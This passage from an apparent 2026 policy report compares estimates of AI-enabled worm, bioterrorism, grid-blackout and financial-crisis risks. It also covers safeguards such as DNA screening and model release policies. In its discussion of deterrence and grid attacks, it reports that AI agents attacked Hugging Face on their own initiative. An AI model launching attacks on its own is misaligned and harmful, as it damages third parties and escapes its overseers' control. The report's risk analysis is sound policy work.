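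The panel was also small, and only four experts replied in a second round, so one or two different answers could noticeably change the median. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of these experts had commented on drafts of the report.

The survey predates Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026. Respondents' median forecasts for when AI would reach the level in the scenario fell between 2029 and 2032, which now looks too late to Halstead and Righetti. Anthropic reports that Mythos wrote 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws, while an earlier model managed two in several hundred attempts. Nobody has independently confirmed those results, and none of the exploits Anthropic has described meets all four conditions. But Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model would reach the level in their scenario if anyone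 could download it without safeguards. If open models continue to follow closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI found, such a model could arrive in the second half of 2026.

### A lone attacker who starts an epidemic

The closest equivalent for biology is Righetti's (2025) *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It concerns one to five people, acting independently of states and terrorist organisations, who make a contagious virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose this group because they are among the attackers least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them.

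His model has six factors:

- how many people there are in each of three groups (biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else who might be relevant)
- what share of each group could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would be able to avoid the authorities and other safeguards
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%
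- how many people would die if it did, which he puts at 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million

In the AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. A panel of experts also judges that AI helps produce satisfactory attack plans. Neither AI companies nor governments respond with new safeguards.

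| Estimate (90% range) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could make such a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. This is mainly because most of the newcomers aren't specialists, and Righetti assumes that non-specialists are less likely to try. He also assumes that AI doubles the share of non-specialists who try. Without that doubling, the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be a little over half as high. Trials of laboratory skill can't test this assumption because it is about motives.

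The results imply that lone attackers would carry out a biological attack about once every 130 years without AI and once every 20 years with it, and that one in five of those attacks would start an epidemic. These rates make the estimates easier to judge, though at the lower rate even a century without such an attack would be unsurprising.

The death figures may understate the expected loss. Multiplying a 0.15% chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 a year, almost twice the 2,000 in the table, probably because the table gives the median of Righetti's simulations and the average is higher. If the results roughly follow a lognormal curve, the average is about four times the median, or around 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 57,000 with it. If AI also helped attackers identify more dangerous viruses, Righetti's own median estimate would rise to 50,000.

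Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and of expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Reading his reasoning may have influenced their numbers. In the worm study, by contrast, he and Halstead left their own estimates out of the short version they gave respondents.

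Righetti's results are also of the same order of magnitude as those of a survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Biologists in that survey gave probabilities of 0.3% and 1.5% for a larger epidemic from any human cause. But Righetti worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

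### Worms and epidemics side by side

Some results of the worm and epidemic studies can go in one table, because both give yearly figures and both assume that AI reaches a particular ability without new safeguards:

| Yearly estimate | Worms | Epidemics from lone attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Damage of at least $10 billion | More than 10,000 deaths |
| Chance without the AI ability | 5–12% | 0.1–0.15% |
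| Chance with it | 15–41% | 0.6–1.0% |
| Increase | 3 to 3.5 times | 6 to 7 times |
| Additional expected damage | $1–10 billion | About $100 billion |

A worm disaster is far more likely, with or without the AI ability, but the additional damage from epidemics is at least ten times as large. The dollar figures in the last row measure different things, however. The worm figure is money that companies and consumers lose, while the epidemic figure is Righetti's conversion of 12,000 additional deaths into dollars, which works out to about $8.3 million per death.

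COVID-19 offers a rough way to compare epidemics and worms in money. Dividing the pandemic's lost output by the deaths in its first two years gives around $900,000 per death. At that rate, 12,000 deaths a year would come with about $11 billion in lost output, just above the top of the range for worms. The two risks are therefore quite close in economic losses, and epidemics are far worse only when the deaths themselves also count, as they should for a government that wants to protect its people.

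The table also leaves out how likely AI is to reach each ability. Mythos may already be close to the ability in the worm scenario. The biological scenario requires an increase of ten percentage points in a laboratory trial, and the Active Site trial found no clear increase, though it tested only mid-2025 models. If AI were ten times as likely to reach the worm ability as the biological one in the coming year, epidemics would lose much of their lead in expected damage for that year.

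### Checkable assumptions and false precision

The best argument for these models is that readers who disagree with a result can find the assumptions behind it. When experts in the MIT FutureTech survey gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, nobody could tell which assumptions produced the number. A critic of Righetti's model can change the 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic in his online calculator and see how the result changes. Researchers can also replace one of his guesses with a measurement from a new laboratory trial.

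Estimating the parts of a risk as well as the total can also expose mistakes. Halstead and Righetti compared the directly estimated baselines with past losses and saw that the baselines were too high. They also found that the authors, experts and superforecasters roughly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about which attackers it would come from. The disagreement matters to governments because measures that stop an amateur may do nothing against a state.

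More detail doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a question into parts sometimes improves forecasts, but also that simple models generally do at least as well as complex ones, especially when data are scarce. Each added factor can introduce an error, and researchers who can adjust many factors can reach almost any answer. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

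A figure such as 0.15% can also look like a measurement when it is mostly judgement. Halstead and Righetti respond that the usual alternative is intuition, which is no less biased and much harder to examine. They give wide ranges and ask readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude guides. The defence is fair, but with estimates this rough, a gap between two risks should affect their ranking only if it is about tenfold or more. The gap between epidemics and worms in the table is close to that limit.

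The models also leave out AI's benefits to defenders. Halstead and Righetti expect better AI to increase the danger from worms for the first few weeks or months, while many users have not yet installed security updates. After that the effect is unclear, because software companies can use the same AI to find flaws before they release a product. If the added danger lasts three months, an estimate that assumes a full year will be much too high.

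Omitted scenarios, by contrast, tend to make the estimates too low. Righetti's model excludes states, larger terrorist groups, laboratory accidents and diseases that don't spread between people, so he suggests reading it as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. The worm study covers only one of many kinds of cyberattack. Neither result covers all the risk from its pathway, and the missing part could be larger for one than for the other. There is even less to compare for infrastructure and finance. Two of the nine cyber models cover sabotage of infrastructure, both with estimates from simulated experts, and none of the models covers a financial crisis.

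## Power grid and financial system scenarios

No one has published a risk model for power grids or banks as detailed as those for computer worms and epidemics. People who study these dangers mostly write scenarios instead, describing a disaster and then asking what would have to happen first or how much it would cost. The most careful grid scenario suggests attackers would find it very hard to black out a large part of the United States for a week. Financial regulators became more worried during 2026, mainly about AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks and payment systems, but they rarely say how likely a crisis is.

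### What a $100 billion blackout would take

GovAI's power-grid report, written by Matthew van der Merwe and published in July 2026, starts from $100 billion of damage and works backwards to the blackout that would cause it, in which about 100 million people lose power for a week. That is 700 million person-days without electricity, at about $143 each. As a rough check, the 2003 blackout cost the United States $4–10 billion and cut power to about 40 million Americans, most of them for a day or so, which is $100–250 per person-day.

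Real attacks on grids have been far smaller. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. If each customer counts as one person, that is at most about 56,000 person-days. The blackout in GovAI's scenario would be more than 12,000 times as large.

GovAI examined two ways to cause such a blackout: damaging critical equipment, and starting and sustaining a cascading failure. The main limit on both is operational, because attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither has a single technical bottleneck that AI could remove to make the whole attack easy.

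AI could plausibly reduce several of these obstacles. It can find software flaws, explain unfamiliar equipment and work on many intrusions at once. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed the kind of coordination GovAI thinks attackers lack. But AI can't stop engineers from driving to a substation and switching equipment by hand, or make a government less afraid of retaliation.

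The need to hit many targets protects the grid only while attacks are unreliable. If attackers must succeed at 40 of 50 sites, and each independent attempt has a 70% chance of success, they will reach 40 only about 8% of the time. With a 90% chance at each site, they will reach it about 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a company that discovers an intruder can warn the others. Still, the example shows how a moderate improvement at each site could make an unlikely plan likely to succeed, and why slow progress in the past might not continue.

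The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is less reassuring than GovAI. It considers security measures unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker. It also cites an earlier scenario from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in which attackers had to take down only 10% of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because causing a blackout is much easier than keeping 100 million people without power for a week. The US Government Accountability Office's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* similarly reported federal assessments that cyberattacks could cause widespread outages of uncertain scale.

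Changes to the grid could help attackers or defenders. Johns Hopkins APL argues that spreading solar panels and batteries across the country greatly increases the number of targets an attacker must disrupt. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell that the expanding grid gives adversaries a growing "surface of attack". Added equipment gives attackers more ways in, but disrupting any one piece does less damage. That benefit disappears if one company's software controls thousands of the batteries, because an attacker could disrupt them all by breaking into that company.

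### Should AI companies plan around this scenario?

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion blackout scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it. It argues that an AI system that let unskilled people coordinate attacks on hundreds of targets would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere, so a company that waited for evidence about the grid would be waiting for evidence of the wrong risk. It adds that the most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but outside a war the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them, so it's unclear how much AI help would add to the risk.

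The argument about states is weakest where deterrence fails. A government already at war has less to lose from escalation, and AI might let it do more damage than it could alone. Deterrence also doesn't work on AI agents that attack on their own initiative, as those at Hugging Face did. Both points are reasons not to treat the fear of retaliation as a permanent safeguard, though neither shows that a week-long blackout is likely.

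GovAI suggests that grid attacks costing $10 billion may be more useful for setting thresholds because they appear "qualitatively easier". At the same cost per person-day, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million for a day. Attacks of that size would also resemble past accidents, which makes them easier to study.

### Deaths and costs in a long blackout

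GovAI's benchmark is in dollars, but past outages allow a rough estimate of deaths. When some 8 million people lost power for about a day in New York City in 2003, about 90 more people died than usual, or 1.1 deaths per 100,000 person-days without power. In Puerto Rico, Nishant Kishore and colleagues found in a 2018 survey that households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity after Hurricane Maria. With 3.3 million residents and 2,975 excess deaths, the rate there was also about 1.1.

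At that rate, the blackout in GovAI's scenario would kill nearly 8,000 people. The close agreement between the two cases is partly luck. The Puerto Rican figure includes deaths from the storm, while New York's outage came during hot weather and ended before most backup generators ran out of fuel. Puerto Rico also received help from the mainland, and a blackout across a third of the United States would leave fewer places able to help. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

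Righetti's model implies that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers, if it reached the ability he assumes. On the estimate above, GovAI's blackout would have to happen three times every two years to match that. Reaching the LEAP survey's threshold of 50 deaths would take only about 4.5 million person-days without power, such as one day in a large metropolitan area. Reaching its $100 billion threshold would take more than 150 times as many person-days.

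The cost of an outage depends heavily on the circumstances. When a winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas in February 2021, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses at $80–130 billion. That is about the same as the loss in GovAI's scenario, even though the Texas outage affected far fewer people. However, the Texas estimate also includes damage from the cold.

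Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge also produced larger numbers in *Business Blackout* (2015), the scenario that the Council on Foreign Relations mentions. It leaves 93 million Americans without power, some for a day and others for weeks, and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. The higher figures come partly from the wider economic losses that follow a long outage. They suggest that a blackout smaller than GovAI's benchmark could reach the $100 billion threshold.

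### When the AI that runs a grid makes the mistake

An AI system could also cause a blackout by accident, for example by forecasting demand badly. AI forecasts rely on patterns in weather, holidays, economic activity and people's behaviour, according to CSIS, and those patterns may not hold when conditions are unlike anything in the training data. Suppose an operator expects demand of 60 gigawatts on a winter evening and arranges for 64 gigawatts of supply. If demand reaches 67, the operator has to disconnect less than 5% of it, usually by cutting off neighbourhoods in turn for short periods. People could die in the cold, but most of the grid would keep running.

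A system that acts directly can do more damage than one that only gives advice. Suppose a company uses AI to manage batteries in a million homes, and the software misreads a price and starts charging them all at once. At 5 kilowatts each, demand would jump by 5 gigawatts, straining the grid about as much as if five large nuclear reactors had shut down together. Protective devices might then disconnect other equipment, which could cause a regional blackout.

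Such an accident avoids the obstacle that GovAI considers most important for attackers, the need to break into hundreds of sites, because the operator has already connected them to one system. But engineers can usually repair the damage without deliberate interference. Once they work out what went wrong, they can switch off the faulty system and restart the grid with older methods, if they still know how to use them. Accidents should therefore be more common than successful large attacks and usually much shorter.

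The LEAP and Metaculus forecasters both expected AI to cause serious accidents, but there is no well-documented case of AI error causing a major blackout. Grid operators have used automated controls for decades, and a failure of a newer AI system might look like an ordinary software fault, so investigators could disagree about which accidents to count as AI-caused.

### Similar models and forced sales

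The financial system has the same weakness when many firms rely on one supplier. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86% of 196 British financial firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79%. Firms described many cloud suppliers as hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

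Firms that rely on the same suppliers can also make the same decisions. Two banks with different models may disagree about whether a bond is safe, so one sells and the other buys. If both use models with the same training and data, both may decide to sell, and the price has to fall further before anyone will buy.

Borrowing can then make a fall in prices reinforce itself. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money, borrows $90 million, and buys $100 million of bonds. If the bonds lose 2% of their value, they are worth $98 million, and the fund has only $8 million of its own money left. If its lender limits its holdings to ten times its own money, the fund can now hold only $80 million of bonds, so it must sell $18 million. Those sales push the price down again, and other funds with the same bonds have to sell too.

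If every 1% fall causes enough sales to push prices down by another k%, an initial fall of d grows to

Total fall = d + kd + k²d + … = d / (1 − k), for k below 1

A 2% fall ends at 2.9% if k = 0.3 and at 10% if k = 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the fall continues until buyers who don't depend on borrowed money arrive or a central bank steps in. AI could raise k by making funds sell the same assets at the same time. It could also lower k if some funds' models triggered purchases when prices had fallen too far.

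There is good evidence for the spiral, but not for AI's part in it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge funds with large debts and similar strategies in several countries' bond markets. Their sales contributed to a fall in French government bonds, though the effects on other markets were limited. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns* reports that similar forced sales amplified a drop in AI companies' shares in July, without spreading to core markets. Neither account attributes the selling to AI models. The July drop reflected investors' doubts about AI as a business, which is a different danger from AI systems that trade.

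Newer AI agents still rarely control trading directly. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of firms in the British survey were using AI agents, but only 2% gave any of them broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than a tenth expected agents to carry out trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. But older trading algorithms already act without waiting for a person, as the 2010 flash crash showed. Agents that only recommend a sale could also cause trouble if hundreds of managers accepted the same recommendation.

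### Faster runs and stopped payments

In *AI Financial Crises* (2024), Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could make a crisis that used to take days or weeks develop in minutes or hours. When a shock hits, each firm must decide whether to stay in the market or run. If the firms' AI models rate the shock as small, they may buy and calm the market. If they rate it as serious, each firm's best strategy is to sell before the others do, and fast systems can all reach that result almost at once.

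Bank withdrawals work the same way. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has reason to withdraw first. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day by phone and computer. An AI agent managing a company's cash could notice a rumour at night and move the money before the finance director woke up. If thousands of companies used similar agents, a bank might have no time to show that the rumour was false.

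A cyberattack on payments can start a financial crisis even if people don't change their minds about what any asset is worth. Suppose bank A owes bank B $5 billion this morning, and B plans to use it to pay bank C this afternoon. If an attack disables A, B must find $5 billion elsewhere or delay its own payment. C may then hold back money from others because it doesn't know which bank will be next. Attackers who alter records can do more damage than those who only shut a system down, because the bank must check that a backup is correct before restoring it.

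Confidence determines how far such an attack spreads. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October that an AI-enabled attack on one institution's critical service could undermine confidence. A bank may lose little if its customers trust it to be working again the next day, but if they start to doubt that their money is still there, the attack leads to a run on deposits.

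### What regulators said after Mythos

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed how regulators talked about these risks. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank was also testing whether AI could lead traders to herd and amplify a fall in prices. A British parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers by the end of the year.

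By August, Bailey was calling AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system. He wrote this as chair of the Financial Stability Board in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers, according to Mint's *AI cyber risk is biggest immediate threat to global financial system*. He worried that models would find flaws faster than banks could repair them, and warned that trouble at one large technology supplier could damage confidence across markets.

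The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in September that break-ins by AI agents reinforced its call for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. In October, deputy governor Sarah Breeden described AI as a "systemic risk" to the global financial system. Cyprus Mail reports that her greatest fear was waking up to find that an attack had paralysed a major bank or a piece of core infrastructure. The Bank wrote in November that more capable agents and openly available models were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

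*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) described calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on big technology companies being slow to fix software flaws.

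These statements are good evidence that regulators take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of how large it is. Supervisors review banks to look for faults, so a deficiency at 92% of banks doesn't mean that 92% could fail. Regulators also have more reason to warn too much than too little, because people will blame them for a crisis they failed to mention. None of the statements includes a probability to compare with the forecasts for epidemics or worms.

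### How finance professionals rank the threats

The Bank of England surveys financial firms twice a year about the risks that concern them most. Its *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), published in April, reports answers that 57 firms gave between 19 January and 16 February. Each firm named the five risks that would have the greatest impact on the British financial system if they happened, then ranked those five by how likely they were and by how hard the firm would find them to manage.

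| Share of firms that named the risk | Geopolitical risk | Cyberattack | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the five with the greatest impact | 95% | 82% | 32% |
| As the greatest of all | 46% | 26% | 5% or less |
| Among the three most likely | 84% | 56% | 23% or less |
| Among the three hardest to manage | 81% | 77% | 11% |

The survey has an advantage over many rankings of AI risk because it measures perceived impact and likelihood separately. Cyberattack rates much higher for impact than for likelihood, so most firms think it would be very damaging but are less sure it will happen. Of the firms surveyed, 93% were also fairly or very confident in the stability of the financial system over the next three years.

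The low figures for AI may leave out some concern about AI-enabled attacks, because firms answered in their own words and the Bank put each answer into only one category. "A cyberattack using AI" might count only under cyberattack. The concerns that the Bank mentions under AI are mainly overpriced shares and job losses, neither of which requires an AI system to attack or malfunction. The published categories don't separate these concerns from fears of AI attacks or malfunctions, so readers can't use them to rank the financial pathway.

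The answers also predate Mythos. The Bank published a newer round on 30 September, and The Straits Times reports that a record number of participants cited AI. The percentage citing AI had already risen from zero in late 2022 to 32% in early 2026, while the percentage citing cyberattack had stayed between 70% and 85%. Some of the latest increase may reflect the fall in AI stocks in July rather than concern about hacking.

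### A $3.5 trillion attack and what the number means

The best-known estimate for an attack on payments comes from Lloyd's (2023), which worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In their scenario, which isn't specifically about AI, a cyberattack on a major payment system disrupts business worldwide and costs $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years. Most of the shock comes in the first year, and Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third.

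The $3.5 trillion is an average over three levels of severity, weighted by their probabilities. Lloyd's gives the losses for the mildest and the most extreme, and the loss for the middle level follows approximately from its other figures:

| Severity | Loss over five years | Stated probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | $73 billion |
| Severe | Roughly $10 trillion | 0.50% | About $48 billion |
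| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | $19 billion |

Lloyd's headline figure of $3.5 trillion is the average cost it expects if the attack happens. The expected loss is $140 billion after allowing for the 96% chance that it doesn't happen.

But the period these probabilities cover is unclear. Lloyd's says they apply to the next five years, yet it also describes the mildest attack as a one-in-30-year event, which means a probability of 3.3% *per year*, or about 15% over five years. The other two levels have the same problem. The expected loss is either $28 billion or $140 billion per year, depending on which reading is right, so a comparison with another annual risk could be wrong by a factor of five even if the scenario itself is sound.

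There is little historical evidence for either reading. The mildest version would cost about 170 times as much as NotPetya, though this compares lost output with direct damage. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes Lloyd's as acknowledging that such attacks "have never been seen". The probabilities are therefore judgements, made before AI systems could complete long attacks on their own.

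Lloyd's began with a stress scenario, which is used to estimate what would happen if a particular event occurred rather than to forecast whether it will. Carpenter and colleagues give an example from the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material from a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a specific Tuesday. The chance of that exact attack is practically zero, but the exercise is useful because an insurer needs to know if such an attack would bankrupt it.

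People judge forecasts and stress scenarios by different standards. A forecaster who gives many events a 10% chance is doing well if about one in ten happens. A stress scenario can be useful if it is possible and exposes a weakness, even if nothing like it ever happens. GovAI's blackout is a stress scenario too, since it shows what a $100 billion attack would require without giving a probability. In its herding tests, the Bank of England examines what AI would do in a market that is already falling, so a bad result wouldn't show that such a fall is coming.

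A scenario with a date, a place and a culprit feels more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should write the scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate their probabilities and losses. They argue that this independence would help limit both complacency and overreaction. Separating the roles can't make up for a lack of data, however.

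Lloyd's used the same general method for a pandemic, which allows a fairer comparison than most. It puts the average loss at $13.6 trillion over five years, with a range from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. The average is almost four times the loss from the attack on payments, and it counts only lost output, not deaths.

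## How far each risk can be reduced

To decide where to spend money, a government needs to know how far more spending would reduce each of the four risks, as well as which is worst. More money may barely reduce a huge risk, while a smaller one may be cheap to reduce because few people have worked on it. Experts expect model safeguards and screening of DNA orders to remove most of the danger that AI could add to epidemics, but they disagree about how companies should release models that could help people write computer worms. Defences for power grids and markets have a longer record, though mostly against accidents and panics that didn't involve AI.

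### Why the worst risk may not be the best place to spend

People who decide where to give money often judge a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, made this framework popular. For a catastrophe, importance is the expected loss, and neglectedness is how little other people already spend on preventing it. In a simple form,

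Loss prevented by an extra dollar = t × L / S

where L is the expected loss per year, S is what society already spends each year to prevent it, and t is the percentage of the risk that a 1% increase in spending would remove.

Suppose risk A has an expected loss of $10 billion a year and society spends $5 billion a year on preventing it. Risk B has an expected loss of $2 billion a year, and society spends $100 million a year on preventing it. If a 1% increase in spending reduces the expected loss from either risk by 0.1%, another dollar prevents 20 cents of losses from A and $2 of losses from B, ten times as much even though B is the smaller risk.

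Many organisations use a simpler rule and allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. The risk management standard ISO 31000 recommends this, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If all risks are equally easy to reduce, the rule gives the same allocation as the formula, because an extra dollar then prevents the same loss whichever risk it is spent on. But the rule would also have a government spend heavily on a risk with high expected harm even if no amount of spending could reduce it.

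Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that organisations worldwide spend about $100 billion a year on cyber defence, so another $100 million would increase the total by only 0.1%. Spending to prevent deliberate epidemics is almost certainly much smaller, which is a reason to put extra money into biology. However, most cyber spending protects whoever pays for it. Much less goes to free software that millions of companies share and nobody owns, so some kinds of cyber defence may be neglected even though the field as a whole is not.

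### What the Delphi experts expected from countermeasures

Participants in the Delphi study rated the severity of each risk twice, first assuming no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows how the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 changed for five risks. The last column gives the fall as a share of the starting risk, calculated from the rounded figures.

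| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Fall in percentage points | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

The risks from dangerous capabilities and weapons fell sharply, but the researchers warn against concluding that they are especially tractable. A risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 8%, and some countermeasures may already have been under way. The study's design can't separate these explanations from real differences in tractability.

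The last column partly corrects for the different starting points, and most of the differences disappear. Weapons and cyberattacks lost about the same share of their risk as dangerous capabilities or misalignment did. Only competitive dynamics stands out, possibly because an expert who assumes that all developers make sensible efforts on safety has already assumed that the race between them is less reckless.

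The researchers kept the description of the measures short because they thought a specific budget, such as a percentage of GDP, would mean little to the experts. One expert may therefore have pictured a law on DNA orders while another pictured better spam filters. The researchers acknowledge that they also didn't ask which measures would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk was. The 12% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore an estimate of the danger left after unspecified measures. It also combines biological and digital attacks, so it doesn't show which of the two the measures would reduce more.

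The study is more informative about who should act. For nearly all the risks, experts gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. The researchers see an incentive problem, because a developer that restricts its model bears the whole burden while most of the benefit goes to others.

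### Safeguards against an AI-enabled epidemic

Williams and colleagues asked biologists and biosecurity specialists about a scenario in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert thought this would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.25%. The experts then estimated the risk with two safeguards in place. The leading models would be closed and protected against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions, and the law in major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The median estimate fell to 0.4%.

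Together, the two safeguards removed about 90% of the risk that AI had added. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, this reduction would save 850 lives a year. At the $8.3 million per death implied by Righetti's dollar figures, the safeguards would be worth about $7 billion a year.

The experts' 0.4% forecast is encouraging, but it assumes conditions that don't exist yet. In the Active Site trial, about 5% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, far below the 50% that Williams and colleagues assumed. If AI helps novices less than assumed, the safeguards have less harm to prevent. The forecast also assumes that no leading model is open, so it isn't a prediction for current policy.

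Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that for some models they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users' questions. He also says they have held up well against sophisticated attacks, though he is judging his own company's product. He worries that competitors will save money by removing their classifiers, which is the incentive problem that the Delphi researchers describe.

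### Three ways to release a model that can write worms

GovAI's survey on worms, described in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, found much less agreement. Respondents imagined a model that helped moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits, the code that lets a worm spread by itself through widely used software. They compared three policies:

- **Open release:** anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards.
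- **Closed release:** the company keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and protects it against jailbreaks.
- **Head start for defenders:** the public gets the closed version, while four large software companies and three vetted groups of flaw-hunters use an unrestricted one. After four months, anyone can download the unrestricted model.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought a $10 billion worm would be less likely with closed release and a head start than with open release. But respondents disagreed widely about the size of the effect, and some expected it to be small.

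Respondents thought safeguards on a closed model would mostly stop amateurs, since a skilled group might steal the model, strip out its safeguards and sell exploits to others. They also thought a company would have trouble identifying suspicious users, because an honest researcher looking for flaws behaves much like a criminal doing the same. Several thought a four-month head start was too short for defenders to repair everything, and some argued that the open release at the end would undo much of the benefit.

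Halstead and Righetti, who ran the survey, don't claim to know which policy is best. Open release helps both attackers and defenders more than closed release does, so the right choice depends on which side gains more from AI, and that may change over time. The survey was small and predates Claude Mythos Preview.

### Defences for the four pathways

Controls on AI models are only some of the available defences. Many of the others would also help against disasters that have nothing to do with AI.

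| Pathway | Defence | Main cost | Speed | Who must act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | DNA-order screening | Staff and software | Works before an attack | DNA companies, lawmakers | Forecasts, and one test that most companies failed |
| Biological | Vaccines | Billions of dollars | Months | Drug companies, health agencies | Strong for COVID-19 |
| Biological | Protective equipment | Stockpiles | Immediate if in stock | Governments, employers | Modest for ordinary masks |
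| Cyber | Patching | Staff time, interruptions | Days to months | Software makers and every user | Good for known flaws |
| Cyber | Early access to AI | Delayed release | Weeks to months | AI and software companies | Finds flaws; effect on attacks unknown |
| Infrastructure | Manual operation | Trained crews | Hours | Power companies | One real attack |
| Infrastructure | Spare transformers | Millions of dollars each | Weeks instead of years | Power companies, regulators | Mostly argument |
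| Financial | Trading halts | Delayed trades | Seconds to minutes | Exchanges | Mixed |
| Financial | Central-bank support | Large loans or purchases | Hours to days | Central banks | Strong for shortages of cash |

Screening DNA orders could stop an attack before anyone falls ill, but only if suppliers do it properly. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no US federal law required suppliers to screen. The study shows that voluntary screening was weak, but not how well a strict, well-enforced rule would work.

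Vaccines have the best evidence of any biological defence. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use. Those vaccines took most of a year to arrive, and governments now hope to have the next vaccine in 100 days. Protective measures such as masks and isolation matter even if a vaccine is certain to come, because they slow the spread until it arrives. If infections doubled every week, ten cases would become about 200,000 in 100 days, but only about 1,400 if these measures lengthened the doubling time to two weeks.

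There is less evidence about how much protective equipment can help. In a randomised trial in rural Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that free masks and encouragement raised mask use from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. Infections might fall much further if nearly everyone wore better masks. But nobody has tested high-grade masks or germ-killing ultraviolet lamps on a whole population during an epidemic, so the case for stockpiling them rests mainly on how they work.

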